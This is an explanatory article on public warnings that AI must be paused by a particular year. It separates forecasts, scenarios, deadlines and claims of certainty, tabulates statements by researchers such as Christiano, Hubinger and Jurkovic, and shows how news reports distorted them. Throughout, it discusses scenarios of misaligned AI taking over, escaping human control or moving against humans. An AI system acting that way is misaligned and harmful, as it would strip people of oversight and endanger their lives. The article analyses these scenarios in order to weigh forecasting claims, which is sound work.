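# Claims that AI must be paused by a particular year, and the case against certainty about the date

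## What does it mean to name a year as the last chance to pause AI?

A dated warning is a public statement that ties the last chance to prevent an AI catastrophe to a particular year or short window. People who make such warnings fear that advanced artificial intelligence could kill or disempower humanity unless the world stops or greatly slows its development by then. On 26 November 2026, Nikola Jurkovic, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for serious risks, published an open letter to his family. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* that Jurkovic saw roughly a coin-toss chance of humanity being "destroyed or disempowered" before the end of 2030, unless the world deliberately slows the development of the most advanced systems.

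Besides a year, the letter gives a probability, a condition, and an outcome that covers two rather different fates. The headline on Faisal's article uses a coin toss on "survival", which is a different outcome, since disempowered people can be alive. Slips like this are easy to make because most of the words in the debate have more than one meaning.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but exact definitions differ. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and proposes measuring this from 0 to 100 percent with the batteries of tests that psychologists give to people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that definition and several others because human thinking is not general in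 any meaningful way. In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses an economic test, defining AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. A system could plausibly pass Alexander's test and still fail parts of the psychologists' battery, so "AGI by 2030" can mean different predictions unless the speaker defines AGI.

Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group often cited in arguments about dates, defines it in almost the same words in *AI Futures Model* (2025).

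Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, with less and less human help. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems that are good at AI research add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better systems. Software improvements can feed back into research quickly, since a company can put a better model to work almost as soon as it has one, while better chips must first be made in factories.

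AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, so part of the loop in which AI improves AI is already running. Nobody knows whether the loop can sustain itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines a self-sustaining loop as one in which AI progress keeps accelerating even with no growth in computing power or in the number of human researchers. Several things could prevent that. Ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones, experiments need computing power, training a large model can take months, and a few tasks that resist automation may hold up all the rest. Chan and colleagues express the first of these obstacles through a quantity r, the returns to research effort. Even if AI did all the research, whether progress accelerated would depend on r. If r is above 1, each round of improvement adds enough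 research labour to make the next round faster, even though ideas are getting harder to find. If r equals 1, progress keeps its pace, and if r is below 1, it slows down.

An intelligence explosion is the very fast rise in capability that some expect from recursive self-improvement. Chan and colleagues use the term to mean that AI compresses years of advances into months or less. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in the 1960s. AI researchers still disagree about whether it can happen, and many reject it, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

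A pause is a deliberate halt to, or strong slowing of, the development of the most capable AI systems. In 2023 campaigners asked for a six-month pause, according to Information Age's *'Superhuman' AI agents are actively stealing your data*. A pause can also be partial. Chan and colleagues suggest, among other options, that authorities could pause particular research workloads in data centres or limit how far capabilities may rise within a given period. Asking for the means to slow down is different from asking to slow down. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support the development of tools to "deliberately pace" the most advanced work. Shivam, in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter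 Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, both point out that this is not a call to pause. Information Age nevertheless reported that the signatories were begging the government to slow AI development. Confusing the two requests matters for dates because the deadline for having the means to pause is normally earlier than the deadline for pausing.

### Which event does the year refer to?

People who quote dates are often dating different things, as thezvi observes in a later post that asks "Time Until What?" At least five events are candidates:

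- An AI system reaches a certain capability. Forecasters may define it by a measurement such as the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. Or they may define it by what a company would choose. For Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, an "Automated Coder" exists once an AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than give up AI for that work.
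- AI research runs without people, who are at most spectators.
- The point of no return passes, after which human decisions can no longer prevent the outcome.
- Visible harm occurs, for example an open seizure of power by AI systems, or a disaster on a smaller scale.
- People die, in the extreme case everyone.

Neighbouring events on this list can happen years apart. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a "Superhuman AI Researcher" as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than only the best human ones. This definition describes a capability, so it doesn't determine when a company hands over the work. A cautious company could have such a system and keep its people in charge for years, while a reckless one could hand over the work too early.

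The order of events is not fixed either. A serious accident might frighten governments into acting before the point of no return, after which an AI bent on eliminating humanity could no longer be stopped. Alexander calls this a warning shot and gives it a 50 percent chance.

Writers also disagree about what the point of no return is. For thezvi, it comes when human decisions can no longer, for practical purposes, change how things play out. Alexander defines it as the point where people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI if it wanted to eliminate them. The world could pass Alexander's point and be fine, because the AI might not want that. Given how much companies now spend on safety, he thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the first AIs past that point will want to eliminate the human population. Someone who says "after 2035 it will be too late" could therefore be predicting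 a disaster, or only that people would no longer be able to prevent one.

Alexander's figures also show how one forecaster could honestly give several different answers when asked for "the year". He gives AGI an even chance of arriving by 2034. He also gives even chances that AI will be obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90 percent of fields less than four years later, and that the point of no return will come less than ten years after AGI. Medians can't simply be added together, so 2044 is only a rough estimate of his median date for the point of no return. The scenario he considers most likely runs faster, with AGI in 2031 and the point of no return around the late 2030s or early 2040s.

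Even a fast scenario has such gaps. *AI 2027*, which Alexander wrote with four others, places the intelligence explosion in 2027. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he says that a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with those of people) could move against humans as early as 2030, once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them. In that scenario, anyone who waited for the first attack before trying to pause AI would be about three years too late.

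Taken literally, the last chance to pause must come before the point of no return, probably some time before, because governments need time to agree on a pause and enforce it. Chan and colleagues warn that it may be too late to act once an intelligence explosion begins.

### Four kinds of statement that contain a year

The event is only half of the matter. It also makes a difference what the speaker is doing with the year. These four sentences are invented:

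- A forecast with a probability: "There is a 30 percent chance that AI research will run without people by the end of 2028."
- A scenario, written to show one possible course: "In March 2028 the company moves its last human researchers to other work, and by autumn nobody there can follow what the systems are building."
- A deadline, chosen as a rule for action: "Governments should have a pause agreement in force by the end of 2028, because being early costs less than being late."
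- An assertion that the date is known: "If the world has not paused AI by the end of 2028, it will be too late."

Different things would count against each of them. Reaching 2029 with people still doing the research would not refute the forecast, since its author gave that outcome a 70 percent chance. The scenario would be a poor one if its steps could not follow from one another, but its author need not think that this exact story will happen. A critic of the deadline has to argue about trade-offs, perhaps that an early pause would do more harm than its defender supposes. Only the assertion depends on a fact about 2028, and that fact has to be certain for the assertion to hold.

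In practice the categories overlap. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe *AI 2027* as depicting "one of many possible futures", but they also say they aim for predictive accuracy, so the scenario is partly a forecast. Several newspapers then treated it as a confident prediction. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project objected that it "cannot confidently predict a specific year" and never could. The newspapers were careless, but putting a year in the title makes the mistake easy to make. The group's own *Q3.5 Timelines Update* is subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", though the text below it qualifies this with "likely" and a condition.

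"We must pause by 2028" is harder to classify, since it can express a deadline or a claim about when the last chance will be. A useful test is to ask the speaker what she would say in 2029 if nobody had paused and nothing had happened. If she was setting a deadline, she can say that the world took a bad risk, has avoided disaster so far, and should pause now. If she was claiming to know the date, she has to say either that she was wrong or that the last chance passed without any visible sign.

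### Reading a forecast that has many dates in it

A careful forecaster seldom has one date in mind. She has a distribution over dates, which means that she spreads her probability over many possible dates. Here is an invented one for the event "AI research runs without people", on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows development:

| Year | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
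| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 12% | 57% |
| 2031 | 9% | 66% |
| 2032 | 7% | 73% |
| 2033 or later | 22% | 95% |
| Never | 5% | 100% |

The most likely single year, which statisticians call the mode, is 2028. The forecaster gives it only a 20 percent chance, so any single year named will probably be wrong. The median, the date by which she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, falls in 2030, when the running total passes 50 percent. A newspaper could report "expert expects 2028" or "expert expects 2030" from the same table. If it switched from one to the other next year, it could wrongly report that she had changed her mind.

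The mode often comes before the median in this field. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI, offers an explanation. The most likely single story has no interruptions, because each particular mishap that could cause one is improbable. But so many mishaps are possible that it would be odd if none occurred. So in the most likely story people lose control of AI at the end of 2027, while the median date is around 2030 or 2031.

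The assumption above the table makes the forecast conditional, meaning that it applies only if the assumption is true. Lifland and colleagues set a similar condition ("assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown"), and so does Jurkovic. If governments did slow development and the event did not happen, the forecast would be neither right nor wrong. This makes it hard to check a warning that was meant to bring about a pause.

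Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster says 20 percent, the event happens about one time in five. Checking this takes many forecasts, and human extinction can happen at most once, so the evidence has to come from smaller predictions about AI. In one such prediction, by Lifland and colleagues, even their most aggressive model gave a probability of under 4 percent that AI would be speeding up AI progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. Less than three months after the forecast, an estimate by METR implied a speed-up of about that size at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. Events given a 4 percent chance by a perfectly calibrated forecaster still happen one time in twenty-five, and METR's estimate has a wide range, so this one miss doesn't prove much. The group still checked the model for errors.

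### Three claims

Most warnings that name a year rest on three claims: that the risk is real, that it may come soon, and that its date is known. Each claim is harder to defend than the one before it, and a person can accept the first, or the first two, without accepting the rest.

Someone could accept that the risk is real but deny that it may come soon, if they think superintelligence would very probably kill everyone but is a century away. Saying that it *may* come soon requires much less than confidence that it will. Alexander gives AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027 and the same chance of arriving after 2045 or never, so he can worry about next year without expecting anything to happen then.

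People who are certain that AI is dangerous can still be unsure when the danger will arrive. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, treats smarter-than-human AI as lethally dangerous, without hedging, but counts the time of its arrival among the "hard calls" that Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to make. They compare the physicist Leo Szilard, who wrote to warn the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have added that the first one would be ready to test in six years. The comparison is a good one for dates, whatever one thinks of their certainty about the danger, because Szilard had good reason to think that a bomb was possible but very little basis for predicting when it would be built.

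Anyone who claims to know the year of an AI catastrophe is also claiming that a catastrophe is coming. But an argument that nobody can know the year gives no reason to think the risk is lower. Not knowing the year could even increase the risk, if it leads people to prepare too late.

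## Who has named a year, and how sure did they say they were?

Hardly any of the people behind the well-known warnings of 2025 and 2026 claimed to know the year. Most said that something *could* happen by a certain date, and some gave a probability. Headline writers and people repeating the warnings later added most of the certainty, though a few of the original speakers contributed to it.

### The warnings in the speakers' words

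Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted his post on X, in which he wrote that AI's own builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Coxon clearly shares the fear, but here he is reporting what other people believe, and he gives no probability. His statement would be true whether every researcher he knew put the chance at one in fifty or at nine in ten.

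Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), replied that he agreed with Coxon and personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. According to NDTV, he also called the risk from present models low and said his worry was superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. He attached no condition to his estimate, so he was presumably allowing for whatever governments and companies may do in the meantime. His window also runs to about 2036, several years past Coxon's.

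In November 2026, Paul Christiano estimated the chances of an AI takeover and of superintelligence within a year. He heads the Alignment Research Center, once ran AI safety at a US government institute, and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, though he stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. In a podcast interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said that an AI takeover looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", and that the risk would be significantly higher if developers went full speed ahead without precautions. He also saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow, whereas his 10% figure seems to be an estimate for the world as he expects it to go.

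In a lecture in Toronto shortly before, he described the risk in words rather than numbers. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he spoke of a "high risk" of takeover within three years and a "material risk" within six to 18 months. The summary that opens the published lectures, Christiano's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), adds that the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

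Hubinger and Christiano may disagree less than it seems. Spread evenly, a 10 percent risk over ten years is about 1 percent a year, the figure Christiano thought too low, so Hubinger seems far less worried. But Hubinger said *more* than 10 percent, he may expect most of the risk to come late in the decade, and he was talking about everyone dying, which is worse than a takeover.

Nikola Jurkovic's letter of 26 November includes an estimate for the end of 2027 as well as its even odds for the period to the end of 2030. Faisal reported that Jurkovic saw a 5 to 20 percent chance that people will be unable to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027, either because an AI system has taken over or because everyday life has been badly disrupted. This is a much broader event than takeover, so the range does not confirm Christiano's 10 percent. Jurkovic presented his numbers as personal assessments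 and has acknowledged that he sees higher risks than many of his peers.

Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compares the arrival of misaligned superintelligence to the European colonisation of the Americas in the New York Sun's *Superintelligent AI Could Seize Control of Governments, Leading AI Safety Researcher Says*. The article opens by saying that life as readers know it could be over "sometime within the next year". That timeframe is in the newspaper's words, and neither the headline nor the opening gives any odds.

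Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risk, has given several estimates. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as putting the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years at 10 percent, and also as putting the risk at more than 50 percent. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives a later figure of 10 to 20 percent and quotes his remark to CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are "really just making a wild guess". It would be odd to read these estimates as claims to know the date.

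Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told the Guardian in December 2025 that humanity would have to choose by 2030 whether to let AI systems train their own successors.

Some campaign groups give dates without claiming certainty. ControlAI, which wants governments to prevent superintelligence, gives no probability on its campaign page, but says that superintelligence "could arrive before 2030". In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 call for a pause, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The statement described companies as racing to build superintelligence in "the coming decade", as The Decoder reported in *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. MIRI's staff are firm about the outcome but give only a loose window.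 In *The Problem*, Bensinger and colleagues say they would be uncomfortable ruling out smarter-than-human AI in the next year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

### The statements side by side

Where a speaker used a word instead of a number, the table has the word in quotation marks.

| Speaker | Date | Window | Event | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
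| Hinton | by August 2025 | next 20 years | AI wipes out humanity | 10% | none |
| Future of Life Institute | October 2025 | coming decade | companies build superintelligence (their aim) | none | none |
| Kaplan | December 2025 | by 2030 | people decide whether AI may train its successors | does not apply | none |
| Coxon | 8 September 2026 | by the end of the decade | AI kills everyone | "could" | none |
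| Hubinger | September 2026 | next decade | AI kills everyone | over 10% | none |
| Christiano, lecture | November 2026 | three years | AI takeover | "high risk" | none |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher | "likely" | no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Christiano, podcast | 16 November 2026 | one year | AI takeover | about 10% | none; higher at full speed |
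| Christiano, podcast | 16 November 2026 | one year | superintelligence | about 1/3 | no slowdown |
| Shlegeris | November 2026 | within the next year (newspaper's wording) | AI takeover | "could" | none in the opening |
| Jurkovic | 26 November 2026 | by the end of 2027 | takeover, or badly disrupted daily life | 5–20% | none reported |
| Jurkovic | 26 November 2026 | by the end of 2030 | humanity destroyed or disempowered | about 50% | no substantial deliberate slowdown |
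| ControlAI | undated | before 2030 | superintelligence | "could" | none |

Nobody in the table says a catastrophe will happen in a particular year, but only Jurkovic's longer forecast and Christiano's forecast of superintelligence include both a number and a condition. Lifland and colleagues come close, using "likely" instead of a number. Hubinger gave odds without a condition. Coxon, whose warning reached more people than all the others, gave neither.

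The most definite prediction that names a year comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* quotes an essay of his that says "by 2030 we'll have AIs" at least as good as the best human experts in every field. The prediction has no "could" or percentage, but it is about AI's abilities, and someone could believe it and still expect everything to go well. The people closest to certain about catastrophe tend not to give a date. Axios lists the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of the chance of catastrophe as 99.99 percent, with no year.

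The commentator Prakash Narayanan is just as certain in the other direction. In Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, he puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". He also gives a 5 percent chance that every human body will have been discarded for a silicon substrate by then, so he evidently doesn't count that outcome as doom.

There is some contrary evidence, but it is hearsay. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was only months from runaway self-improvement. People inside the companies may well say such things in private, and a table of public statements would miss them.

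The rows are not independent of one another either. METR's report of 5 November on the pace of progress at Anthropic was the biggest influence on Lifland and colleagues, and Christiano cited it too. Jurkovic works at METR, as does Ajeya Cotra, who also warned in November of very rapid progress. Mother Jones pointed out that Cotra and Christiano are married. Several warnings in the same month are therefore weaker evidence than they look. According to Mother Jones, the consensus even within this community is that the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months, and are "certainly not inevitabilities".

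### How Coxon's warning changed in the retelling

Coxon attributed the belief to other people, used the word "could", and gave a period ending with the decade. A retelling of the sentence can get at least these three details wrong.

Axios quoted the sentence accurately but opened its article by saying that three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade". One of them, Hubinger, had given the *next* decade as his window, so the opening shortened his forecast by about six years. An article in Fortune (2026) softened the claim, saying that "some" people working on AI believe it could "threaten human life" by the end of the decade, which is much weaker than saying it could kill everyone. The New Indian Express' *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide* attributed the belief to Coxon himself, writing that he had "warned that AI could kill all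 of humanity by 2030". A few lines later, the same article says the developers believe AI could become *powerful enough* to kill humans by then, which is a different claim because a system with that power might never use it.

Coxon gave no odds, but Hubinger's reply did, so many readers saw the warning and a percentage together. Hubinger had written "I personally think", but Gaydio, a British radio station, began its report with "There is a more than 10% chance" and named the source only at the end of the sentence. Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'* explained that the number was his own and not an official estimate by Anthropic. Gaydio and a second article in Fortune (2026) also reported a chance that AI "could" kill everyone. That is a weaker claim than a 10 percent chance that it will, and Hubinger's own wording leaves some doubt about which he meant.

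Two months later, Faisal says Hinton gave a 10 percent chance of human extinction within a decade, but Bensinger and colleagues quote Hinton giving that figure for 20 years. Someone who followed all this coverage could easily combine "2030" and "10 percent" into one forecast that none of these speakers made.

The retellings also dropped most of Coxon's argument, which doesn't depend on a date. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate, though not fake, given the pressure it operates under. He argued that researchers who can see the hazards keep going because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop.

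All of these versions kept the word "could", but some retellings of Christiano dropped it. Twyman, in *Why Humans Should Remain in the Loop*, wrote that Christiano "recently said most will die" from an AI-related event before the end of the decade. Christiano's figures that month were for takeover, and the highest was even odds, assuming people build AI as fast as they can. Twyman changed the outcome, the odds and the condition. The same interview can be retold without these changes. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, sounds just as alarmed as Twyman but still says that nothing is certain, that the events "may plausibly happen" within 6 to 12 months, and that this depends on nobody acting quickly.

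Even careful reporting can alter a forecast through small changes in wording. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, kept the odds in the headline and explained below it that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen. But Christiano had said only that the risk was nearer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and "about 10%" sounds more precise. His "over the next year" also became "next year", which a reader in November will probably take to mean 2027. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives a three-year window for the roughly 50% odds, while the summary that opens the published lectures gives none.

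Headline writers can also replace the forecast event with a different one. The headline of tportal's Croatian article *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* presents Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, as having warned of the end of the world by 2027. According to the article itself, 2027 was the year in which AI might achieve fully autonomous programming, and the authors called this the most likely estimate, not the only one. In the scenario's worse ending, humanity dies in 2030.

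### A title and the text below it

Authors can understate the uncertainty in their own forecasts. The subtitle of the AI Futures Project's post of 10 November states that the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027, hedged only by the opening words "looks like".

Lifland and colleagues write that a Superhuman AI Researcher, able to replace a company's human researchers, "will likely arrive" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which beats the top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. Neither forecast is quite about an intelligence explosion.

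How far the subtitle overstates this depends on what "happen" means. If the explosion happens once AI can do the research by itself, the subtitle should have included "probably". If it happens only when AI has left human experts behind in nearly everything, the second forecast is the relevant one, and the lower part of its range is below 50%. The subtitle also leaves out the condition, which is a strange omission because the post goes on to call for a pause, and a pause would make the prediction fail.

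The forecast relies on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. One of the post's simple extrapolations has the automated researcher arriving in mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues also say that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they think it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions.

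The title had room for "probably", though not for all of that. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the post, also left out the condition in his own announcement, which thezvi reproduces: "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". The certainty in this case came from the source, not from a newspaper. Thezvi, who puts an automated researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than even odds, worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility.

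Kokotajlo's view again sounds firmer on the page introducing his debate with Ege Erdil, a more sceptical forecaster. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) first reports that Kokotajlo thinks it more than 50 percent likely that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil puts the chance at around 20 percent. A few paragraphs later, Patel writes that "Daniel, of course, expects superintelligence next year." Both statements could be accurate, because people often say they expect something when they think it a little more likely than not. But "of course" would lead most readers to think he is sure.

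### Why name a year at all?

One possible reason for naming a date is to attract attention. Fortune (2026) compared the audiences of three resignation posts. Coxon's passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike, leaving OpenAI in May 2024, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and drew 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", drew about a million. Neither quote contains a date, but Coxon's date may not explain his larger audience, because he also wrote about everyone dying and senior colleagues publicly agreed with him. Fortune attributed the difference more to a changed political climate than to the argument.

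Naming a year also helps with planning, which doesn't require certainty about the date. Christiano thinks the companies would need at least several months, and possibly six to 12, to secure their systems against theft. If there is a serious risk within a year, they would have to start at once, which they could not learn from a warning without a date. Jurkovic advised his family to keep two weeks of food and water at home and some cash, which is sensible preparation for a 5 to 20 percent chance of serious disruption. Thezvi considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

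The simplest explanation is that people say these things because they believe them. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but admit in private that they are afraid. If he is right, people still at the companies are more worried than they say in public.

Coxon, Jurkovic, Kaplan, ControlAI and Patel all settle on 2030 or the end of the decade, but they are dating five different things: everyone's death, death or disempowerment, a decision, the arrival of superintelligence, and AI that matches the best experts. Those events should not all fall at the same time, so sincere belief doesn't explain why the dates match. They probably chose 2030 partly because it is a round number.

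### Are the warnings a form of marketing?

A company that says its product might end the world is also saying that the product is very powerful, which may attract investors. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, calls the case for existential risk "a speculative hypothesis amplified by a speculative financial bubble". Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, thinks today's language models are a dead end. According to The Decoder, he called it "intellectually dishonest" of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to warn of the dangers while building the kind of system he warns about.

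*Skrita igra velikih*, an article in the Slovene magazine *Moški svet*, suggests a different motive for the calls to slow down. It notes that they came as the companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. If the law slowed the release of new models, expensive hardware would keep its value for longer and cheaper rivals would find it harder to compete. The article compares the companies to American airlines, which lobbied in 1938 for a strict regulator that then kept cheaper competitors out for 40 years.

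Coxon expected to be accused of marketing and wrote in his post that it was "not a marketing stunt". He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic two months before any of his equity vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024, which put millions of dollars of his equity at risk, according to 80,000 Hours. Jurkovic's employer takes no money from the AI companies.

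This is a good answer for those three, but it doesn't cover everyone. Hubinger still works at Anthropic, though his statement is unlikely to promote the company, since he added that it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one. Speakers who have left the industry can still gain an audience from a frightening date, or donations if they run a campaign. And giving up a fortune to warn about 2030 is evidence that someone is sincere, not that he has the year right.

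## What would have to be known to be certain of the year?

A sincere speaker may still lack evidence for her date. The claim "pause by the end of 2027 or civilisation collapses" can illustrate how much evidence she would need. Few public figures put it that flatly, but some come close. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes US congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, who wrote that restraining the AI companies "can't wait until 2027".

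The claim is true only if all of these are true:

1. AI that can do AI research without people arrives by the end of 2027.
2. It leads quickly to superintelligence.
3. People do not have the result under control.
4. The uncontrolled AI is able to bring down civilisation, and does.
5. A pause that began after 2027 would come too late.

### What evidence would each step need?

Arrival by 2027 is the easiest step to find evidence for, because researchers can measure what AI does. A forecaster needs a measurement that rises as AI gets better at research, the level at which research no longer needs people, and a reason to think that growth will continue until then. Researchers have measured many growth rates, but the level required is much less clear. In his forecasts on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander lists several things that could make AI arrive later than the trends suggest: computing power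 may run short around 2028, there is less training data near the top of the human range, and models may never properly learn to remember.

The step to superintelligence is harder to date. Alexander calls the speed of recursive self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his model. Progress depends on both research talent and computing power, and nobody has seen what happens when there is far more talent than computing power. He thinks progress could "fizzle out completely for lack of compute, or it could go vertical". The only direct evidence would come from watching recursive self-improvement happen, and by then a warning may be no use.

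To be sure that people will not control the result, one would have to know that every safety method available by then will fail on a system smarter than its testers. Yudkowsky and Soares believe something close to this. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* finds three explicit premises in their book: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys people as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this are doomed. If true, those premises would establish the loss of control and most of the step about collapse, but none of them contains a date.

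Lawfare, which reviewed the same book, considers its thesis unproven. Nobody has settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The last matters most for a date, because accidents, laws or better safety methods could all come first. Alexander, for example, puts the chance that the first AIs past the point of no return want to eliminate humanity at 20 percent with companies' current level of safety work, but would put it at 50 percent if they did only as much as normal business incentives encourage. So whether people will control the AI of 2027 depends partly on decisions companies have not made yet.

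Nobody can test predictions of collapse by experiment. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technology at the research organisation RAND, said that predictions of extinction look like quantitative forecasts but are "better understood as prophecies", because they all involve untestable assumptions about how events lead to extinction. According to *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (L.A. Times, 2026), he and his colleagues had examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate). They accepted that extinction "cannot be ruled out", but thought that anyone trying to cause it would have to overcome significant constraints.

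Their findings are weaker evidence against a collapse of civilisation, which could happen with billions of people still alive. But "collapse" is vaguer than "extinction", and anyone who claims to be certain of a collapse should say what would count as one.

The claim that stopping later would be too late tends to get the least attention. To be certain of it, someone would have to know when the point of no return will come and how quickly governments could act before then. Alexander gives a 40 percent chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause sometime before the point of no return, so he evidently doesn't think 2027 is clearly the last opportunity.

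### How sure can someone be of all five?

Suppose a speaker is 90 percent sure of each of five steps, given that all the steps before it have happened. She will sound confident about any one step, but she should be only 59 percent sure of the whole claim, because 0.9 to the fifth power is 0.59. To be 95 percent sure of the whole, she would need to be about 99 percent sure of each step. Even to be 50 percent sure, she would need about 87 percent for each.

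The words "given that" make her number for superintelligence conditional. It is her estimate of how likely superintelligence is to follow quickly if AI is already doing the research by the end of 2027, not of how likely it is in general.

Alexander's forecasts show how easily this goes wrong. He gives a 25 percent chance that AGI, by his knowledge-work test, will arrive by 2027, a 25 percent chance that the point of no return will follow within three years, and a 20 percent chance that the first AIs past that point will want to eliminate humanity. Multiplying these gives a 1.25 percent chance of a hostile and unstoppable AI by about 2030.

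That figure is almost certainly lower than Alexander's own would be. If AGI arrived by 2027, progress would have been faster than he expected, so the gap to the point of no return would probably be shorter, and companies would have had less time for safety work. If the chance of a short gap in that world is 50 percent and the chance of hostile aims is 35 percent, the result is 4.4 percent, more than three times as high.

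### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes his account, which uses the statistician Nate Silver's forecast about Donald Trump as an example. Silver had listed six stages that Trump would have to get through to win the 2016 Republican nomination, and Trump got through them. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver estimated Trump's chances at the later stages using his existing opinion of Trump, when he should have asked what he would think after watching Trump win the earlier ones. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know they should do this rarely change their minds enough when the success is only imaginary.

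He also objects that there may be more than one way to reach the end, in which case some of the stages are not necessary. His other objection is that people avoid extreme probabilities, so a long list of stages will make any outcome look improbable. Six stages at 50 percent each give a combined probability of less than 2 percent, whatever the stages are, and a motivated sceptic can lower it further by adding more.

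Yudkowsky called the blogger jefftk's estimate for cryonics, which means freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. jefftk replies that his probabilities were conditional and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He admits that an early version had so many catch-all categories that they added up to a 75 percent chance of failure for "other reasons". But he still recommends the method, which businesses routinely use to estimate what share of people will get through each step towards a purchase. He says it works a lot better than guessing the final share directly.

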